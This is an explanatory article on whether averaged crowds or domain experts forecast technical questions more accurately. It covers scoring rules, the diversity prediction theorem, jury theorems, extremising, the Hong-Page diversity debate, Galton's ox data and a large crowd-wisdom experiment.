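# How accurate crowds and experts are as questions become more technical

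## Crowds, experts, technical questions and how forecasts are scored

Judgmental forecasting means predicting events using human judgment rather than a statistical model alone. Researchers, governments and public websites often collect predictions from many people and combine them into a single forecast, called the aggregate, usually by taking the mean or median. Many people believe that the aggregate beats the judgment of experts, an idea often called the "wisdom of crowds".

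That may not hold when a question needs specialised knowledge. Most people can make a sensible guess at the weight of a suitcase, but few can judge whether a new drug will pass its final trial or how high an AI system will score on a test of graduate-level physics. Averaging their guesses helps if their errors fall in different directions, but not if most of them err in the same direction. Studies can also reach opposite answers from the same data, depending on how they define the crowd and the experts and how they score the forecasts.

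### Who is in the crowd, and who is the expert

A lay crowd is a group of people with no special knowledge of the subject and no record of forecasting skill, such as survey respondents, students or online workers. A platform crowd consists of the people who choose to use a forecasting site such as Metaculus, or a prediction market, where participants trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Some of these users are specialists. In *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), a review for the US think tank IFP, Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin point out that markets often include experts, and that good forecasters rely on experts' public statements anyway.

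Superforecasters are generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The term comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team in a tournament that the US intelligence research agency IARPA ran in the 2010s. Each year the project gave the title to the top 2% of its participants and put them in elite teams, according to its researchers, whom Yagudin quotes in the discussion under an earlier review, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022). The Forecasting Research Institute describes superforecasters in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* as people with a track record in short-term forecasting. Such a record is at best indirect evidence of skill on decade-long questions.

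Domain experts have professional or research knowledge of the subject of the question. *Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2016) distinguishes vertical expertise (rank and recognition in a field), horizontal expertise (having worked on the particular topic) and contextual expertise (knowing the specific setting). A famous professor may have only the vertical kind. Expertise depends as much on the question as on the person. A reader of the 2022 review objected that an intelligence analyst who specialises in the politics of the Horn of Africa might, in a tournament, be forecasting the price of the rouble, a subject on which the analyst is a layperson.

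Authors use all these words loosely. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, a benchmark for AI forecasting systems, call their superforecasters "expert forecasters", and *AIA Forecaster* (2025) calls them "expert superforecasters". The experts in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) are ten people with good past results whom Metaculus hired. None of these people need special knowledge of the subject. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) classes the same sort of people as crowds, calling them "small, select crowds". In *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025), "superforecaster-level" refers to the combined forecast of several professional forecasters rather than one person's forecast.

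Whether superforecasters are classed as experts or as part of the crowd can change a study's headline finding. Suppose that on one set of questions the lay crowd has an average error of 20, while superforecasters and domain experts each have an average error of 12. From the same data, an author who counts superforecasters as experts can report that experts beat the crowd, and one who counts them as a select crowd can report that the crowd matched the experts.

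### Technical and difficult are different things

Technicality is how much specialised knowledge a person needs to understand a question and to know the relevant facts and trends. Difficulty is how far from the truth even the best-informed forecasters tend to be. The two come apart easily:

| | Low technicality | High technicality |
|---|---|---|
| Low difficulty | Will 1 January be a public holiday in France next year? | What is the boiling point of pure ethanol at sea level? |
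| High difficulty | Will this coin land heads? | Will a new cancer drug succeed in its final-stage trial? |

A physicist and a ten-year-old should both say 50% for the coin, so we can't use coin tosses to find out whether crowds or experts forecast better. A chemist can recall the boiling point, while most other people would have to guess. Specialists clearly know more about the drug trial, but it is unclear how much of their knowledge helps predict the outcome. Most of the disagreement about crowds and experts concerns questions like the drug trial.

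Comparing crowds with experts stops making sense for the most technical questions. Leech and Yagudin give the example of research mathematics, where people without deep training will mostly not understand the questions, so their answers cannot be expected to beat a simple baseline.

Studies rarely measure how technical their questions are, so comparing results from everyday subjects with results from specialised ones also means comparing studies that differ in other ways, such as time horizon. Karger and colleagues ask for forecasts on a single data series at eight horizons, from seven days to ten years, and forecasting ten years ahead is a very different task from forecasting seven days ahead, even on the same subject. Studies also differ in how they choose questions. Karger and colleagues mix questions from prediction markets with questions built from templates, such as whether the number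 of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. A study that draws mostly on slow-moving series will make cautious forecasters look good, while one that picks questions because experts disagree about them will make all forecasters look worse.

IFP's review adds that many studies don't control for crowd size, whether both groups answered the same questions, or how often each group could update its forecasts. Someone who revises a forecast the day before the outcome has an advantage over someone who answered months earlier, regardless of how much either knows about the subject.

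### Scoring a forecast

The simplest measure of accuracy for a numerical estimate is the absolute error, the distance between the estimate and the truth. If someone predicts that an AI system will score 70 on a test and it scores 82, the absolute error is |70 − 82| = 12. But users sometimes need the correct order more than the correct level. A forecaster who ranks ten treatments correctly but places each one 20 points too high has a large absolute error, yet their forecasts are still an excellent guide to which treatment to pick. For this reason, DellaVigna and Pope also score their forecasters on rank order.

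A forecast of 70% is neither right nor wrong when the event happens, so probabilities need a different treatment. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) and some other papers sum the squared differences over every possible outcome, which doubles the score on a yes/no question, so the same forecast can score 0.2 in one paper and 0.4 in another.

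The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. An 80% forecast scores ln(0.8) = −0.22 if the event happens and ln(0.2) = −1.61 if it does not. Higher scores are better, and the maximum for a yes/no question is zero. In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) note that much recent work reverses the sign, so that lower scores are better. They also note that the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score.

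Both rules are "proper", meaning that forecasters get the best average score by stating what they really believe. It is easy to invent a rule without this property. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* considers paying people the probability they gave to the actual outcome. A person who believes that a die has a one-in-six chance of showing a six would then earn 0.72 on average by honestly saying 17%, and 0.80 by saying 5%. With the Brier score the exaggeration costs something. A forecaster who believes the chance is q but states p expects a score of

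q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Stating p = q makes the squared term zero. The remaining term, q(1 − q), does not depend on the forecast. If q is the true chance given everything anyone could know, this term is the difficulty of the question on the Brier scale. It is 0.25 for a fair coin and about 0.01 for an event that is 99% certain. A group that scores 0.10 on one set of questions may therefore have shown less skill than a group that scores 0.20 on another, so comparing scores helps show who forecasts better only if both groups answered the same questions.

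The Brier and log scores differ most in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. A forecaster who says 99% and is wrong gets a Brier score of 0.98, and one who says 99.9% gets 0.998. The same change lowers the log score from −4.6 to −6.9. Proper rules can therefore rank the same forecasters differently, as Waghmare and Ziegel warn. If nine of ten events happen, and Ann gave each a 99% chance while Ben gave each 70%, Ann has the better Brier score (0.098 against 0.130) but Ben has the better log score (−0.44 against −0.47). This matters for technical subjects, where one group may be much surer than the other that some development won't happen.

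A single score also mixes two abilities, calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that stated probabilities match frequencies, so about 30% of the events to which a forecaster gives 30% happen. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that do not. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) sets out the general result that the Brier score is the sum of a calibration loss and a "refinement" loss, which comes from giving the same probability to events that turn out differently. Suppose that 30 of 100 events will happen. A forecaster who gives every event 30% is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish between events, so the calibration loss is 0, the refinement loss is 0.21, and the Brier score is 0.21. A forecaster who gives 60% to each event that goes on to happen and 40% to each that does not is badly calibrated but sorts the events perfectly,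 so the calibration loss is 0.16, the refinement loss is 0, and the Brier score is 0.16.

Subject knowledge might mainly improve discrimination, while practice with probabilities might mainly improve calibration. If so, a specialist who has never made a scored forecast could know the subject best and still score worse than other forecasters.

### Three comparisons that sound alike

"The crowd beat the experts" can refer to an averaged crowd against one expert, to an averaged crowd against averaged experts, or to one person against another. Suppose the true value of some quantity is 100 and ten people estimate it (the numbers are again invented):

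| | Estimates | Typical individual error | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five laypeople | 70, 90, 105, 115, 130 | 18 | 2 |
| Five domain experts | 88, 92, 97, 104, 109 | 7.2 | 2 |

The averaged crowd, with an error of 2, beats the typical single expert, who misses by 7.2, but only ties the experts' average. Individual experts are much more accurate than individual members of the crowd. Which comparison matters depends on the decision. Someone choosing between one consultant's forecast and a free public forecast needs to compare a single expert with the averaged crowd. An agency that could survey either fifty specialists or fifty members of the public needs to compare the two averages. That is also the fairer test of whether knowledge helps, because both groups benefit from averaging. An employer deciding whom to hire needs the comparison between individuals.

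Comparing a crowd's average with an expert average can still be unfair if one average combines many more forecasts than the other. The public survey behind the comparison in *AIA Forecaster* has about 49 answers per question, and the superforecaster survey has about eight. The method of combining forecasts also affects the result. For example, forecasts of 2%, 3%, 5%, 5% and 60% have a median of 5% and a mean of 15%. Metaculus uses a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, and other organisers weight people by past accuracy or push the combined probability towards 0 or 1. If only one group's forecasts are combined in these more elaborate ways, the difference in scores partly reflects the method.

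### Simple baselines

Beating another group of people is weak evidence of skill if both groups would have lost to a rule of thumb, such as the no-change forecast, which assumes that the latest value will persist. Economists have long treated it as a serious benchmark for exchange rates. *Forecasts of Period-average Exchange Rates* (2025), a discussion paper from Australia's central bank, reports errors as a ratio to those of a no-change forecast, so a ratio below 1 means a smaller error. The paper compares two versions of the no-change forecast, one starting from last month's average and the other from the rate on that month's final day.

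Trend extrapolation assumes that the recent rate of change will continue. If the best AI score on a test was 50 last year and is 60 now, a no-change forecast for next year is 60, a straight-line trend gives 70, and a percentage trend gives 72. If the maximum score is 100, either trend must eventually slow, and one would hope that a specialist could predict when. The Forecasting Research Institute compared its participants with both the no-change and trend-extrapolation baselines in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. A group may understand a technical subject very well and still forecast it less accurately than trend extrapolation does.

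### Levels and dates

That tournament had two kinds of questions. In a level question, forecasters predict how high a measure will be on a fixed date, such as the best AI score on a particular benchmark. In a date question, they predict when something will happen, such as the year an AI system first wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Forecasters who differ slightly about the speed of progress can give similar forecasts of a score on a given date but very different forecasts of when it will reach a threshold. This happens when progress is slow and the threshold is far away. Suppose a score stands at 60, and one forecaster expects it to rise by one point a year while another expects two. They forecast scores of 62 and 64 in two years, but the first expects the score to reach 80 in twenty years and the second in ten.

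Date questions are also hard to score. A level question resolves, meaning it is settled by a stated rule once the outcome is known, on schedule, but a date question may stay open for decades. Karger and colleagues score forecasts on open market questions provisionally against the platform crowd's latest estimate, but such a score measures agreement with the crowd and can't show that anyone was more accurate than it. Early resolution can also distort scores. Metaculus gives the example of whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030, which can resolve Yes at any time but No only at the end. After an early Yes, the site keeps counting the remaining days at a score of zero, because otherwise people could gain by starting near 100% and lowering their forecast later. Studying only the questions that have resolved so far makes forecasters who expected fast progress look more accurate than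 they are, because the sample includes the milestones that came early and omits the ones still to come.

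## Why averaging helps, and when it should fail on technical questions

Averaging cancels errors in different directions, but not errors that most people share. Simple formulas show how much a crowd gains from averaging and how large a shared error must be before the crowd does worse than experts.

### The diversity prediction theorem

Suppose n people estimate a quantity whose true value is θ. Call their estimates x₁, x₂, …, xₙ and the mean of those estimates c. Each person's error is the distance from their own estimate to the mean plus the distance from the mean to the truth:

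xᵢ − θ = (xᵢ − c) + (c − θ).

Squaring the right-hand side gives (xᵢ − c)² + 2(xᵢ − c)(c − θ) + (c − θ)². When we average this over all n people, the middle term disappears, because deviations from a mean add up to zero. Rearranging what is left gives

(c − θ)² = average of (xᵢ − θ)² − average of (xᵢ − c)².

The squared error of a crowd's average answer equals the average squared error of the individual answers minus the variance of those answers. Scott Page of the University of Michigan calls this the diversity prediction theorem.

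For example, suppose a suitcase weighs 20 kg and three people guess 14, 20 and 32. Their mean is 22. The individual squared errors are 36, 0 and 144, which average 60. The squared distances from the mean are 64, 4 and 100, which average 56. The crowd's squared error is 60 − 56 = 4, so the crowd is off by 2 kg. One person guessed the exact weight and beat the crowd, which is consistent with the theorem because the theorem compares the crowd with its average member, not its best.

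If three other people guess 26, 32 and 44, the spread is still 56, but the mean is 34, so this crowd is 14 kg out. Disagreement alone therefore doesn't make a crowd accurate, although a crowd must be accurate if every member is. The LessWrong essay *Collective Error = Average Individual Error* objects to using the theorem as an argument for deferring to the average opinion, and *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) points out that ability and diversity play unequal roles in it.

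*The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) explains that the average does better than a randomly chosen answer under any strictly convex measure of error, not only squared error. A strictly convex measure penalises each additional unit of error more heavily than the last. The Brier score is a squared error, so the diversity prediction theorem applies exactly to probabilities. If two people give 50% and 90% to an event that happens, their Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.01, which average 0.13. Their mean forecast of 70% scores 0.09, and the difference of 0.04 is the spread of their forecasts.

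With absolute error, the mean guess can be just as far off as the guessers are on average. The second group of guessers missed by 6, 12 and 24 kg, an average of 14 kg, and their mean guess was also off by 14 kg. Averaging reduces absolute error only if the guesses "bracket" the truth, with some too high and others too low.

Many people don't expect averaging to improve accuracy. Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012), in an early draft called *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, told 96 adults about a committee whose five members misjudged film attendance by 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 people on average. When asked how large the error of the committee's average forecast would be, 67 answered 30, the average of the members' errors. That is the worst possible result, and it occurs only if all five members err in the same direction on every film.

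### Shared bias and correlated errors

The theorem describes one set of answers after the truth is known. To compare a crowd with experts in advance, we need the error to expect over many questions. Suppose that each forecaster's error is a shared bias b plus a personal deviation that averages zero over many questions and has standard deviation σ. Suppose also that the deviations of any two forecasters have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average of n deviations is then

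(1/n²)[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n],

and the expected squared error of the averaged forecast is

b² + σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

Page gives an equivalent formula in terms of variance and covariance. As n grows, (1 − ρ)/n shrinks towards zero, but b² and ρσ² remain. Bias is error in the same direction on question after question, such as always expecting technology to advance too slowly. Correlated error changes direction from one question to the next, but many people share it on each question. For example, a thousand people may all read one misleading article about a drug trial and another about an election.

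The following numbers are invented. A lay crowd of 500 has a bias of 10, an individual spread of 30 and a correlation of 0.1. Experts have a bias of 3, a spread of 15 and a correlation of 0.3, which is higher because they share training and read the same research. The crowd's expected squared error is

10² + 30² × (0.1 + 0.9/500) = 100 + 91.6 = 191.6,

and the square root of this is 13.8. This root-mean-square error is on the same scale as the original estimates. The same calculation gives the other rows of the table.

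| Forecast | Bias | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| One layperson | 10 | 31.6 |
| 500 laypeople, averaged | 10 | 13.8 |
| One expert | 3 | 15.3 |
| Five experts, averaged | 3 | 10.4 |
| 500 laypeople, averaged, on a question where they share a larger bias | 30 | 31.5 |

Averaging more than halves the lay error, and the crowd beats a single expert even though each member is only about half as accurate as the expert. Nineteen laypeople would be enough to beat one expert. But the crowd loses to five experts, and would lose even to two, whose average has an error of 12.5. Recruiting more laypeople would hardly help, since even an infinite crowd would have an error of 13.8.

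If the crowd's bias rises to 30, its error rises to 31.5, about the same as that of one layperson with a bias of 10, which cancels the gain from averaging. The crowd's expected squared error is b² + 91.6, where b is its bias. One expert has an expected squared error of 234, so the crowd is more accurate than one expert if its bias is below about 11.9. Five experts have an expected squared error of 108, so the crowd is more accurate than five experts only if its bias is below about 4.0. If its bias is between these two values, the crowd is more accurate than one expert but less accurate than five.

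Correlation also matters. If the laypeople's deviations were independent, the crowd's error would be 10.1, slightly lower than the five experts' error, even though the crowd has a larger bias. Mannes and colleagues cite a 1978 result by Robin Hogarth that less expert but independent judges can outperform more expert judges whose errors are correlated. Averaging helps much less when the experts all rely on the same model of their subject.

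### Condorcet's jury theorem and its reversal

Yes/no questions have a similar theory, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose that each voter has the same chance p of being right, that p is above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Condorcet's jury theorem states that the chance of a correct majority then rises with the number of voters and approaches certainty. With 101 voters, a majority is right if at least 51 of them are right, which has probability

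Σ C(101, k) pᵏ(1 − p)¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 51 to 101,

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of 101. If each voter has a 55% chance of being right, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If each has a 45% chance, the majority is right only about 16% of the time. With 1,001 voters these figures become more than 99.9% and less than 0.1%. A larger crowd thus makes matters worse when its members are slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

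This can easily happen on technical questions. Someone who has only read news reports about promising medicines may assume that a drug entering its first human trial will probably reach the market, although most such drugs fail. If most laypeople reason this way, a majority vote will be wrong about most drugs.

Independence is also hard to achieve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns that a secret ballot does not make votes statistically independent, because voters share evidence, concepts and methods. One remedy is to assume independence only among voters facing the same evidence, but the theorem then requires voters to be right more often than not whatever the evidence is, which is implausible because evidence is sometimes misleading. Under more realistic assumptions, the accuracy of a very large group approaches the share of cases in which the evidence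 favours the truth, plus half the share in which it favours neither side. If the evidence is misleading on 20% of questions and helpful on the rest, a million voters will be right only 80% of the time.

A small group can beat a large one whose members are equally able. Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos (2018), in *Smaller crowds outperform larger crowds and individuals in realistic task conditions*, modelled groups that face mostly easy questions and a few on which most members are wrong. According to a Santa Fe Institute summary, the best size is around five to seven. Suppose four questions out of five are easy, and each member has a 90% chance of getting an easy question right and a 40% chance of getting a hard one right. One person is right 80% of the time, a group of five deciding by majority vote 86%, and a group of 101 only about 80%. The large group gets nearly all the easy questions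 right and nearly all the hard ones wrong, while the group of five still gets about a third of the hard ones right by chance.

### Choosing a few good members

A simple average or majority vote also gives little weight to rare knowledge. If five people in a group of 505 are experts, their answers make up about 1% of the average. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017) proposes the "surprisingly popular" method to correct this. Relying on the single best member also avoids the problem, but that person is hard to identify. Mannes and colleagues give the example of Sung Won Sohn, who was the most accurate of roughly 50 economists on a *Wall Street Journal* panel in the second half of 2005. In the following six months, his forecasts ranked 34th for economic growth and 32nd for inflation.

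*The wisdom of select crowds* (2014) proposes ranking people by expertise and averaging the top few, typically three to six, as a compromise between relying on the best expert and averaging everyone. Tournament organisers do something similar when they put their best forecasters in elite teams. Averaging the top few leaves out the least knowledgeable people, and it only requires identifying the better members, which is easier than identifying the best one. It also loses little of the benefit of averaging, because the first few people provide most of it. In the invented example, going from one expert to five lowers the error from 15.3 to 10.4, while going from five to fifty lowers it only to 8.9.

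Averaging everyone's answers works best when people differ little in ability, their answers often fall on both sides of the truth, and nobody can reliably tell who is best. At the other extreme, if someone has a cardiac arrest in a restaurant, the other diners should look for a doctor rather than take a vote. Technical questions are closer to this case because people differ greatly in what they know. But averaging only the most knowledgeable people requires some way of identifying them. Few people have a track record on questions that take a decade to resolve, and credentials may be a poor guide to forecasting skill.

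### Bias, information and noise

The formula for an average treats all differences between forecasters as error. But forecasters can also disagree because one of them knows something the others don't. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) separates these sources of disagreement with the BIN model. In the model, bias is systematic over- or underestimation of probabilities, information is the part of a forecaster's judgment that varies with the outcome, and noise is variation unrelated to the outcome.

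They illustrate these terms with a game in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters state the probability of two heads. The Brier scores below follow from their descriptions of the forecasters.

| Forecaster | Forecast of two heads | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Knows only that the coin is fair | Always 25% | 0.188 |
| Also learns the result of the first toss (information) | 0% or 50% | 0.125 |
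| Wrongly believes that heads has a 60% chance (bias) | Always 36% | 0.200 |
| Mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one (noise) | 0% or 50% | 0.250 |

The informed and the noisy forecaster give each forecast equally often, so nobody could tell from a single answer which of them gave it. Over many rounds, only the informed forecaster's answers vary with the outcome.

In the full model, an event happens if a hidden quantity Z*, the sum of all relevant signals, is above zero. Each forecaster relies on an estimate of Z*, called Z. Bias is the mean of Z minus the mean of Z*, information is the covariance of Z and Z*, and noise is the variance of Z minus that covariance. Information is scaled from 0 for knowing nothing to 1 for omniscience.

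They applied the model to the Good Judgment Project's forecasts from 30 days before each question resolved. Removing all noise would have cut ordinary participants' Brier scores by roughly 50%, removing bias by about 25%, and supplying all missing information by the remaining 25%. Superforecasters had much less noise than untrained individuals (0.28 against 1.02) and more information (0.60 against 0.32). By the model's estimate, lower noise accounts for 0.06 points of their advantage in Brier score, lower bias for 0.04 and better information for 0.02. The researchers acknowledge that the noise term might include systematic effects the model omits, but they consider this implausible after testing the model on simulated and experimental data.

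These proportions may not carry over to technical subjects. IARPA wanted the tournament to measure general forecasting ability, so it chose varied questions that would depend as little as possible on specialised knowledge. Information probably matters more when the question is whether a particular chemical reaction will work. Averaging could make the forecasts of a group of non-chemists less erratic, but it could not supply facts that none of them has.

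### Pushing averages towards 0 or 1

In a follow-up paper, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (2022), the same team found that simple averaging improves forecasts almost entirely by reducing noise. Prediction markets and some more complex statistical methods also reduced bias and combined information better.

Averaged probabilities tend to be too close to 50%. One reason is that probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. Someone who should say 97% can err upwards by at most three points but downwards by far more, so noise pulls the average of high probabilities down and the average of low probabilities up. The other reason is that averaging treats disagreement as noise, which discards knowledge that only some members have. Extremising corrects for this by moving the averaged probability towards 0% or 100%.

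Suppose that an event has a starting probability of 50%, and that two people each have a separate piece of evidence that would justify raising it to 80%. In terms of odds, each piece of evidence multiplies the starting odds of 1:1 by four. Someone who had both would reach odds of 16:1, or 94%. The average of the two forecasts is still 80%, so it is too cautious. A common formula for extremising is

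pᵃ / [pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ],

where p is the average and a is a number above 1. With a = 2, it turns 80% into exactly 94%. But if both people had read the same report, there would be only one piece of evidence, 80% would be right, and extremising would make the forecast overconfident.

Extremising can move a forecast in the wrong direction. Suppose two people both start at 20%, and each raises their forecast to 40% after seeing separate evidence. Someone with both pieces of evidence should forecast 64%, but the formula, again with a = 2, lowers the average from 40% to 31%. For this reason, several authors have argued that forecasts can't be combined properly without knowing what the forecasters would have believed before seeing their evidence. Extremising should help most when specialists hold different evidence. If a lay crowd leans towards the wrong answer because of a shared misconception, extremising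 will make its forecast worse.

### Does diversity beat ability?

Hong and Page (2004) make a bolder claim for groups in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They simulated problem solvers searching for the highest value among 2,000 points on a circle, where each point had a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver has three numbers, such as 1, 4 and 11. It checks the points that many steps ahead, moves whenever it finds a higher value, and stops when none of its three numbers leads to one. In a group, the next solver starts where the last one stopped, and the search ends when no solver can find a higher value.

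Hong and Page ranked all possible solvers by individual performance, then compared the ten best with ten chosen at random. When the solvers' numbers ran from 1 to 12, the random group reached an average value of 94.5, compared with 92.6 for the ten best. With numbers up to 20, the averages were 96.1 and 93.5. The best solvers had similar numbers and tended to get stuck at the same points. Hong and Page concluded that "diversity trumps ability" and supported this with a theorem. It assumes that no solver always finds the best solution, that whenever one solver is stuck another can make progress, and that there is a single best solver.

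In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), Abigail Thompson, a mathematician at the University of California, Davis, criticized both Hong and Page's theorem and their simulation. She gave a counterexample in which two solutions have the same value, so solvers can move between them without making progress. Her more important objection was that the theorem is trivial once corrected. Suppose there are six different solvers and unlimited copies of each. Fifty random picks will almost certainly include all six. The best fifty out of 10,000 random picks will almost certainly be fifty copies of the top solver, which do no better than one copy. The theorem therefore compares all the solvers working together with the best one working alone. Thompson also argued that the random groups in the simulation did well because they were random, not because they were diverse. When she built groups with the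 highest possible diversity by Hong and Page's measure, they did worse than the median random group.

In a statement at the end of The College Fix's *Mathematicians refute oft-cited 'diversity trumps ability' study*, Page replied that he and Hong had merely neglected to state the assumption that no two solutions have equal value. He added that the theorem gives one set of sufficient conditions, and that either diversity or ability can win under others. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* rejects most of Thompson's objections as incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, but finds value in her point about randomness. *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) disputes that point too.

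Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, did the most to explain the disagreement. They reproduced the original result: random groups won on 97.6% of 1,000 random landscapes (sets of values on the circle). They also found that the diversity measure Thompson used counts the solvers (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) as completely different, although they use the same three numbers. Groups that covered as many different numbers as possible beat the random groups, which supports Hong and Page's explanation.

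But the values in the original model are random, so a solver that does well on one landscape has no advantage on the next, and the "best" solvers are not experts in the ordinary sense. Grim and colleagues made the landscapes smoother, so that neighbouring points had similar values and skill carried over between problems. On sufficiently smooth landscapes, groups of the best solvers won, though by a small margin (0.760 against 0.756 in one case). Random groups won again when solvers could draw on a wider range of numbers. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, a later analysis by other researchers, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models give no reliable evidence of when.

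Even where the result holds, it is weak evidence about forecasting. A solver in the model can check immediately whether a new point is better, and the group keeps every improvement, so an unskilled member can never make the group's answer worse. Forecasters can't check their answers in advance, and an uninformed forecaster can make an average worse.

### What the theory predicts

If the bias and correlation formula describes real forecasters well, averaged crowds should usually beat single experts on everyday questions. Their lead should shrink or disappear against an average of even a few experts. As questions become more technical, laypeople should increasingly err in the same direction, so adding more of them should not help. Researchers can test this by checking whether most of the crowd's answers fall on the same side of the correct answer.

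Experts could still be less accurate than a lay crowd if they share a bias, such as excessive optimism about their field. In the invented example, the lay crowd has a bias of 10 and becomes more accurate than the five experts once the experts' bias exceeds about 9.6. On questions that everyone finds difficult, knowledge should make little difference, and both groups should score close to a simple baseline. Superforecasters should do best where careful use of public information is enough, and their advantage over domain experts should narrow where the relevant facts are hard for outsiders to find or understand.

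The theory does not specify how large these biases and correlations are. If lay crowds are as accurate as averaged experts on technical questions with known outcomes, either laypeople share less bias than expected or experts share more.

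## Laboratory tests on factual and estimation questions

Researchers can measure a crowd's shared bias directly by asking for facts they already know, such as a country's population or the biopsy result for a mole. They can also choose the subject and ask hundreds of people the same question. The most famous data of this kind come from a livestock show rather than a laboratory.

### Galton's ox

Visitors to the West of England Fat Stock and Poultry Exhibition in Plymouth paid sixpence each to guess what an ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed. The statistician Francis Galton borrowed the entry cards, discarded 13 that were defective or illegible, and analysed the other 787. In *Vox Populi* (Galton, 1907) he reported a median guess of 1,207 lb and a true weight of 1,198 lb.

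Both figures were slightly wrong. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went through Galton's papers and found that the ox weighed 1,197 lb, which was also the mean guess. The median guess was 1,208 lb, an error of 0.9%. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) is among the publications that still repeat the uncorrected numbers.

One competitor guessed the exact weight, 352 guessed too low, and 434 guessed too high. The split was nearly even, so the crowd had little shared bias. The individual guesses were also good. Half of them lay between 1,162 and 1,236 lb, and the standard deviation of all the guesses was about 62 lb. Because the mean had no error, the diversity prediction theorem implies that their root-mean-square error was also about 62 lb, or 5% of the ox's weight.

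Galton thought the average competitor was about as well qualified to judge the ox as the average voter is to judge most political issues. F. H. Perry-Coste, a reader from Cornwall, disagreed in a letter to *Nature*. He suspected that most people who entered such competitions were butchers, farmers or others who worked with cattle, and that many entered often and learned from their mistakes. He called the result a "vox expertorum", a voice of experts, rather than a voice of the people. In his reply, Galton (1907) inferred that many competitors were not experts, because so many people had entered and some of their guesses were wildly wrong. But he admitted he had no facts to test this, and suggested that future entry cards ask for the competitor's occupation.

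The standard example of a wise lay crowd may therefore be an average of experts' estimates. Nobody can compare the butchers' average with everyone else's without knowing who the butchers were.

### A thousand questions in fifty subjects

One question about one ox is also weak evidence about crowds in general. In *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019) tested crowds on 1,000 questions in 50 subject areas. Nearly 100 undergraduates found existing collections of questions online and picked 20 at random for each subject. In 20 subjects the answers were numbers, such as the population of a country, the price of a product on Amazon or the calories in a dish. The other 30 subjects had multiple-choice questions and included tree species, classical composers, logic puzzles and the emotions shown in photographs.

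The researchers recruited 1,707 US residents through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. Participants earned 40 cents for each subject they completed and up to 20 cents more for accuracy, and a timer discouraged them from looking up answers. More than 100 people answered each question in each version of the experiment. The crowd's answer was the median for numerical questions and the most popular choice for the others.

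Simoiu and colleagues then ranked the crowd's answer among the individual answers. On numerical questions, the crowd ranked on average at the 66th percentile, meaning it was more accurate than about 66% of individuals. On multiple-choice questions it ranked at the 60th, but ties make this figure hard to interpret. If 80% of people answer correctly and the crowd does too, it ties with them and is placed in the middle of that group, at the 60th percentile, even though no answer could have been better.

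When the researchers scored everyone on all 20 questions in a subject instead of on single questions, the crowd rose to the 86th percentile in numerical subjects and the 87th in multiple-choice ones. It rose because it was more consistent than individuals. Someone who makes an excellent guess about one product's price often makes a poor guess about the next, so most people's average rank over 20 questions is close to the middle. A crowd that is moderately good every time therefore ranks above most of them.

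How far the crowd outperforms individual participants depends on the subject. The crowd's average rank on single questions was about the 62nd percentile for both retail prices and the populations of countries. Over the full set of questions, its rank rose by 32 points for prices but only 13 for populations. No group of participants was reliably good at prices, but some people consistently did well on populations, and the crowd ranked below them. Across all 50 subjects, the more consistently some people outperformed others, the less the crowd's rank rose.

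This fits the theory that averaging works best among people of similar ability, and it suggests that the crowd's advantage over its best members should shrink in technical subjects. But Simoiu and colleagues did not rate how technical their subjects were, and their "experts" were the participants who scored best. They did not recruit domain experts, such as demographers to estimate populations or botanists to identify trees, so the study only compares the crowd's averaged answers with those of its own members.

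The researchers also randomly assigned participants to see different information about earlier answers. One group saw no earlier answers. A second saw the three most recent answers, a third saw three answers from the most confident people, and a fourth saw the consensus so far (the running median or the most popular choices).

| Information shown | Crowd's percentile, numerical questions | Average relative error, numerical questions | Crowd's percentile, multiple-choice questions | Multiple-choice questions right |
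|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 22% | 60 | 72% |
| Three most recent answers | 69 | 17% | 60 | 72% |
| Three most confident answers | 67 | 16% | 59 | 71% |
| Consensus so far | 63 | 19% | 57 | 67% |

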